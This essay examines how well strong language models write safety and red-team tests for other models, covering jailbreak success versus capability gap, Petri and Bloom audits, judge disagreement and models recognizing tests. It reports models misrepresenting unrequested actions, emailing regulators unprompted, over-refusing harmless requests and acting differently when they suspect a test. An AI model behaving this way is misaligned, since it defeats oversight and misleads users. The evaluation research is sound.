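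Some questions will remain uncertain, and the most honest approach is to report results with and without them. If a model fails 30 of 60 confirmed questions and all 40 uncertain ones, its failure rate is 50 percent on the confirmed questions and 70 percent on the whole set. The uncertain questions are worth keeping because a stronger model or a later proof may settle them.

### Valid questions that may not matter

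A question can be valid and still be a poor test because it is trivial or unlike real use. Nobody disputes the answer to the counting question GPT-4 wrote about Joey Votto, but few people need a model to answer it. An invalid question, such as one with a wrong answer, should be corrected or removed from any test. Whether to keep a trivial one depends on what the test is for.

The same question can have a doubtful answer and also rely on a trick. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a comment on an online forum, Metacelsus quotes a question asking which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists have made only a few atoms at a time. That answer may be wrong, because nobody has made enough oganesson to see whether it is a gas. Metacelsus also calls the question a "gotcha", and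 even if the answer is right, the question mostly tests whether a solver notices the trick in the date.

Easy questions are the right choice for some purposes. Kelly and colleagues chose simple, familiar questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, and also selected them for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a frontier model fail them. Such failures show that a model can't be trusted completely even on simple tasks, but not how often it fails at them in general, because the researchers went looking for surprising cases. The failures are also concentrated in visual perception, which was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers.

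Models tend to write unrepresentative questions even when nobody asks for tricks. The math problems in CHASE need only basic arithmetic, but they average 255 words, and Patel and colleagues admit that some of the generated text is unnatural or hard to follow. A model may fail such a problem because it loses track of the long, clumsy text, even if it can do the arithmetic. Researchers would need to compare the problems with a sample of questions people actually ask to find out whether such failures matter in practice.

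## Using strong models to write safety and red-team tests

In safety testing it matters even more whether a failure would occur in practice, because developers use the results to decide whether to release a model. They also need far more tests than people have time to write. The argument for giving this job to strong models goes like this:

1. Strong authors find more failures than weak ones.
2. The failures they find carry over to other models.
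3. The tests resemble situations in which a model could do real harm.
4. So strong models should write the tests.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for attacks. The second holds only for some kinds of tests, and the third is the hardest to support.

### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the first premise. In it, 22 open models tried to make 29 target models comply with harmful requests, which gave more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Every pairing used the same 50 requests. The attackers used four published red-teaming methods, and a separate model judged the targets' replies. The researchers used versions of the attackers that wouldn't refuse the task, because refusals would have hidden how skilled the models were.

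Attacking models with higher scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro succeeded more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. Panfilov and colleagues report a correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Targets with higher scores were also harder to break. The researchers used the best result any attacking model achieved against each target, since an attacker needs only one method that works. This best result declined gradually as targets' scores approached the top attacking model's score of about 62 percent, and steeply above that score.

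Success therefore depends on the capability gap, the difference between author and target on a general benchmark. Panfilov and colleagues define it as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where *a* and *t* are the shares of MMLU-Pro questions that the author and the target answer correctly. Their fitted curve for a typical target is a sigmoid, a flattened S:

attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73 × gap − 0.79))

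| Author's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

The curve leaves out four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B), which resisted attacks much better than their scores predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason. Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. A developer can apparently make a model much more robust than its ability suggests, though later Llama models fit the curve again.

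The curve is less reliable at the extremes. For gaps below −3.5, it predicts a success rate of about 0.1 percent or less, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the observed rates did not exceed 20 percent. The strongest commercial models were only targets, and all of them outscored every test-writing model. Predictions for test-writing models stronger than a frontier target are therefore extrapolated from results on older and weaker targets.

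All these results come from adaptive search, in which an author had up to 25 tries at each request, could use the target's earlier replies, and needed only one success. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 31 percent over 25 tries would require only a 1.5 percent chance on each. Panfilov and colleagues didn't test attacks written for one target on another, so the curve doesn't measure how well a fixed set of attacks transfers. Some of a strong author's advantage may be skill at adjusting to replies, which doesn't help once the questions are fixed.

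They also used the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, treating a person as an author with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8 percent. That score is a rough stand-in, because a knowledge test doesn't measure skill at red teaming, and people carry what they learn from one attack to the next. The forecast is less useful as a prediction about people than as a warning that any author who stops improving may become less effective against newer models.

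### Skills that a general benchmark misses

A model's success at red-teaming correlated more closely with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good red-teamers rely on persuasion. If so, the model that writes the hardest mathematics problems isn't necessarily the best choice for writing safety tests. Similarly, smaller models built the hardest games in *Environment Duels*.

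Training can also make up for some lack of ability. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that models trained for red teaming did better than a Qwen3-8B without that training on kinds of harm that were not part of their training. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the researchers reported the best saved version for each target used in training. They also tried rewarding the models for variety, which sometimes helped but made training unstable and ruined some runs. Perez and colleagues also had trouble with variety in 2022, when their more successful red-teaming models became repetitive.

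OpenAI has trained a red-teaming model on a larger scale by having it attack the company's other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model had the highest average attack success rate of any method compared, well above that of human red-teamers, but says it isn't better than people at everything. The model succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against newer ones. That difference could come from a capability gap or from better safety training in the newer models.

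A model that writes attacks also needs to know why its last attempt failed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing the work of explaining failures and writing new attacks when the target is an AI agent. The target was best at explaining why an attack had failed, because it had seen everything that happened during the task, but a separate model was better at writing the next attempt. Without the target's reasoning, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percent less often.

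Giving the author model examples of successful attacks from previous work may also help. When Brown and colleagues did this, the model's attacks succeeded on 16 of 50 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32 percent), compared with 6 (12 percent) for a standard method. A weaker author model with good information could therefore outperform a stronger one without it, though nobody has tested this directly.

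### Which safety tests carry over

Evidence for the second premise has to come from giving other models the same tests unchanged. In the insecure-code study *Usability as a Weapon*, tasks aimed at DeepSeek-V3.2 transferred to other models more than 87 percent of the time for one kind of requirement and 5 to 16 percent for another. All four models had handled the 33 cases safely before the researchers added the requirements, so a general tendency to write insecure code doesn't explain the failures. Tasks with a third kind of requirement, tested across all the models, mostly transferred 25 to 45 percent of the time.

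The lower rates appear to come from about 20 cases each, because 5.0 and 15.8 percent match 1 in 20 and 3 in 19. Their 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 1 to 24 percent and from 6 to 38 percent, but the difference between the two kinds is still far too large to be due to chance.

The kind of task that transferred best may have done so because of how the researchers defined it. Those tasks asked for a feature that conflicted with the security rule, so no program could fully satisfy both, while the other two kinds always allowed a secure solution. A task with conflicting demands can still be a fair safety test, since a good programmer would object to the requirement. But if nearly every model fails such a task, that is weaker evidence of a shared defect than if they failed one with a secure solution.

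Successful transfer can also mean different things depending on whether the attack moves to a newer or an older model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* tried attacks aimed at one generation of Google's Gemma models on the others. In the paper's interpretation, if old attacks still work on a new model, its safety improvements may be superficial, and if new attacks work on an old model, the weakness may be longstanding. The evidence for differences between generations is limited because there were only three searches per model. Comparing two models gives six results, which can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the usual two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10.

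Some safety tests check whether a model is too cautious. *ORFuzz* (2025) used a program to search for harmless requests that a model would wrongly refuse, and found that tests aimed at Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 transferred less well to other models than those aimed at Phi-3.5 and Mistral. It then built a fixed set of 1,855 requests that at least three of its five target models had refused. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters each refused 71 percent of the set, while the 3-billion version refused 51 percent. The smallest model did best, whereas larger models usually do better on knowledge tests. Safety failures can come from how a developer trained a model as well as from the model's abilities.

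Attack prompts tuned on strong models can fail on a weak model because it can't follow them, so a low attack success rate may reflect inability rather than safety.

For these reasons, a fixed set of attacks is better at showing that a known weakness remains than at showing that a model is safe. Even then, researchers need a baseline of the same requests without the attacks, since some might have succeeded anyway.

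### Model-written tests of ordinary behavior

Many of the failures that worry developers happen without an attacker, such as when a model encourages a user's delusions or reports work it never did. The 2022 red-teaming work by Perez and colleagues included an early test of this sort, a harmless question about being invisible. Newer tools have a model write whole scenarios and then act them out.

Anthropic launched Petri, an automated testing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an author model receives a short instruction about what to investigate. It plays the user, simulates the tools the tested model tries to use, and adapts the scenario as the conversation continues. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

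Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each write tests from 181 starting instructions, giving 362 conversations per tested model. Three judge models scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them. Using test writers and judges from several companies makes it less likely that one model's preferences decide the ranking. But Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges, and the published averages combine scores from both writers' tests, so they don't show whether each writer's tests would have produced the same ranking.

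Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on how many of the instructions could bring out a given behavior, a number that is largely arbitrary. For example, a deception score of 0.2 doesn't mean a model deceives one user in five.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures a single behavior in depth. One model invents scenarios from a description of the behavior and acts them out, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. Scores of 7 or more count as an occurrence. The first benchmarks covered four behaviors in 16 models, with three sets of 100 scenarios for each pairing of model and behavior. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote all the scenarios.

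Gupta and colleagues then checked how much the results depend on which model writes the test. They used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to give models odd habits, and compared the altered models with ordinary ones. When four models took turns acting out the same scenarios, Claude Opus 4.1 was best at separating altered from ordinary models. GPT-5 barely brought out one habit, becoming more cheerful as the conversation went on. On that habit, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about one point with GPT-5 and about six with the other three test writers. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments such as coding tasks.

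The subjects a model chooses when it writes test questions can also affect the result. When asked to write questions that test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model given the task. A tested model could seem more or less biased depending on which of the two wrote the test.

The reasoning effort of the model that writes the tests can also change how the tested models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how strongly they favored themselves when judging, and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples given to the test-writing model and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversations. It was only 0.38 when they varied the test-writing model's reasoning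 effort, a level of agreement that could be due to chance with so few models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setup, but the order of the other three depended on the effort setting.

### Questions without an agreed right answer

A test of values may have no correct answer to check against. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests that brought the values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

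Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the requests, because each tends to produce different topics and styles. A model rated how strongly each reply from the 12 tested models favored either value. Zhang and colleagues focused on scenarios where these ratings varied widely. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 distinct scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

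Disagreement among models was a useful sign of problems in the specification. Judges found that all five OpenAI models tested violated OpenAI's own specification in 1.1 percent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 percent of scenarios on which those models strongly disagreed. If five quite different replies all seem to break the rules, the rules may conflict.

Selecting for disagreement finds different problems from selecting for transfer. If every model makes the same mistake, the transfer rate is 100 percent and there is no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined some of these cases separately. In one, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present any point of view on request. Whether that refusal is a failure depends on which part of the specification takes priority, which can't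 be determined from a transfer rate.

### Authors that refuse and judges that disagree

Tests written by models may cover the most dangerous topics least. Zhang and colleagues report that serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented in their scenarios because safety measures blocked many requests for scenarios about them. This is a particular problem when the strongest models write the tests, since developers may give those models the strictest safeguards. Developers can use internal versions that don't refuse, but outside testers may not have access to them, so human experts will probably have to write some of these tests.

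Judging the replies is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues had three models decide whether 5,000 replies followed OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 percent of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and o3 in 35.5 percent. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the scenarios where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five had a problem 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 percent of the time if one judge's objection was enough. The voting rule therefore changed the result by more than many of the gaps between models that such tests try to measure.

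A scoring threshold can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) describes a model whose misalignment rate was either 26.87 or 42.00 percent, depending only on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Judges tend to choose round numbers, so many replies can score exactly at a threshold. When the researchers averaged over the probabilities the judge assigned to different scores, the rate was 32.71 percent under either rule.

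Judges do better when the behavior is easier to recognize. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used four judges to decide whether agents had broken the rules while pursuing a goal, and at least three agreed in 96.5 percent of valid runs. At least three of four coin flips will match 62.5 percent of the time, so the result is impressive, but less so than it looks. In *Bloom*, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the model and the humans agreed most on clear cases. Gupta and colleagues had refined their judging prompts partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes, which probably improved its agreement with the human scores.

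Even a good judge produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of conversations, and a judge catches 90 percent of these but flags 3 percent of the rest. It will flag 4.7 percent of all conversations, more than twice the true rate, and 62 percent of those flags will be false alarms. Using a strong model to write the tests doesn't solve this problem, since its subtler scenarios may produce more borderline replies.

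An attack success rate is an incomplete measure of risk because it doesn't measure how often people attempt an attack or how much damage a success would do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also cites an argument by Friedler and colleagues that red teaming can't effectively assess harms that arise when people use AI in social settings. Both objections apply just as much to tests written by people, so they are reasons for caution about the third premise but not for preferring human authors.

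### Tested models that recognize the test

A well-written scenario can still look like a test to the model that receives it. Anthropic reports that many capable models recognize tests and behave differently in them, which could make a model seem safer than it is. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tried to remove unnecessary clues, such as implausible users and obvious temptations. It rewrote the instructions and had a classifier send unrealistic messages back to the model that wrote them. Together, these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent.

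But some tested models then took fewer unrequested actions, which would normally look like an improvement in safety. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the temptations had become so subtle that some models missed or ignored them. A model can therefore pass a more realistic test because it never noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured how realistic Petri conversations look by showing a model one test transcript and one from real use and asking which seemed more real. The model would pick a perfectly disguised test half the time. To make the tests more realistic, they had the test-writing model draft several versions of each message and had copies of the tested model criticize the drafts and pick the most realistic one.

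| Tested model | Ordinary Petri conversations that passed as more real | After the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improved versions still usually lost. These figures probably overstate how often models recognize tests on their own, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test and gives it a real conversation for comparison. Counting only spontaneous remarks about being tested would understate how often they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9 percent for such remarks in one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

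Making Petri's scenarios more realistic raised scores for worrying behavior in three of the four models but lowered them for GPT-5.5. The ordinary scenarios had often provoked GPT-5.5 into drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, because they showed it clear wrongdoing and left it no person to consult. The more realistic versions rarely did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. Unrealistic tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

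Making tests more realistic also has drawbacks. The author model tended to drift from the behavior it was supposed to test, especially when GPT-5.5 gave the feedback, because GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the test into account in only about 9 percent of its comments, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. Using the same computing budget for longer conversations with several branches produced more worrying behavior but less realism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the usual author, so the experiments don't show how much a stronger author would help. Better wording alone may not make tests realistic enough. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving the author a generator of convincing user messages did not make whole conversations more realistic.

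It is still unclear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused that difference and arose in a fifth of the episodes, it would lower the measured rate of unsafe behavior from 39 to 36 percent. But more obviously dangerous tasks may make the model both more suspicious and more cautious. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right response might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

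Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing this awareness altered safety behavior, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In other work, adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. These results may conflict partly because one name is used for several abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring test recognition in open models and found that the results were barely correlated, so a model that never mentions a test may still respond to signs of one.

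### What a clean result is worth

The value of a test that finds nothing depends on how likely the author was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose the odds are even that a model has a certain flaw. One author would catch it 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If that author finds nothing, then

P(flaw | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1) = 17 percent

If the model writing the tests would catch the flaw only 15 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of the flaw from 50 percent to 46 percent, which is almost no reassurance. This is the best reason to use strong models as test writers, since a confirmed failure is equally real whichever model wrote the test.

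| Who looked for the flaw | Chance of catching it | Chance that it exists if nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A weak author, once | 15% | 46% |
| The weak author, in ten independent attempts | 80% | 16% |
| A strong author, once | 80% | 17% |
| The strong author and an independent one that catches half of all flaws | 90% | 9% |
| The same two authors, if the second misses everything the first misses | 80% | 17% |

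Ten attempts by the weak author do as well as one by the strong author only if the attempts are independent. If the author never produces the right kind of scenario, more attempts won't help. The last two rows show why a second author is useful only if it can produce the kinds of scenarios the first one misses.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the tested model can recognize tests. If a flawed model recognizes half of the tests that would otherwise have exposed it and behaves well in them, the chance that the strong model's tests catch the flaw drops from 80 to 40 percent, and a clean result leaves a 38 percent chance that the flaw exists.

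Researchers can estimate a test writer's chance of catching a flaw by planting flaws on purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, for automated investigators to examine. Some planted flaws are too easy to find because the models readily disclose them, so a high success rate may not carry over to models that hide their flaws well. The *Bloom* tool distinguished altered models from ordinary ones for nine of ten planted habits, and in the tenth case the ordinary model turned out to have the habit already. But Bloom's test writer starts with a description of the behavior, which makes its task much easier than discovering an unknown one.

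A clean result also can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent scenarios, its true failure rate on scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. This limit applies only to the kinds of situation the author included in the test.

### Designing a test around these limits

A good safety test would have several authors, including strong models from different developers and at least one model trained for red teaming. Testers should publish the results for each author's questions separately, so that readers can see whether the ranking of the tested models depends on one author's style. Trying the questions on models with planted flaws would show whether the authors miss different flaws. If they all miss the same ones, adding a person with experience of real incidents would help more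 than adding another model.

Each model that writes tests should produce a fixed set of questions and also run an adaptive search. The fixed set allows fair comparisons between models, as long as the testers leave out the scores of any model whose failures helped select the questions. The adaptive search looks for weaknesses that the fixed set misses, with the same number of attempts against every model. Combining the two into one score would mix a comparison of models with a measure of how hard the test-writing model searched. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, makes such designs easier to build because it lets users adjust the test-writing model and the tested model separately. It also includes Bloom, which can give every model identical prompts.

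Baselines should include scenarios that nobody selected for difficulty. They should also include plain versions of the harmful requests, to show how much the attack contributes. A harmless task of the same length and complexity would show whether a weak model can follow the prompt. For behavioral tests, a version of the scenario without the temptation would show how often the judge flags misbehavior when the model had no opportunity for it.

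People should read every serious failure a judge reports and a random sample of the conversations it passes. If they find no missed failures in a sample of 100, fewer than 3 percent of all passed conversations probably contain one. They should also check whether the tested models noticed the opportunity to misbehave, since realistic scenarios can make it too hard to notice. Experts should write or commission tests on topics that the models writing the tests refuse to cover.

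Testers also need to renew the tests regularly. Gupta and colleagues warn that models may get better at recognizing Bloom's scenarios if these end up in training data. Testers can keep part of the old set private to check for known weaknesses, and replace the rest with questions written by newer models. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing systems again whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. On their curve, attacks on a target that scores 80 percent on MMLU-Pro have a predicted success rate of 8 percent when the model writing them scores 60 percent, and 31 percent when that model is as capable as the target.
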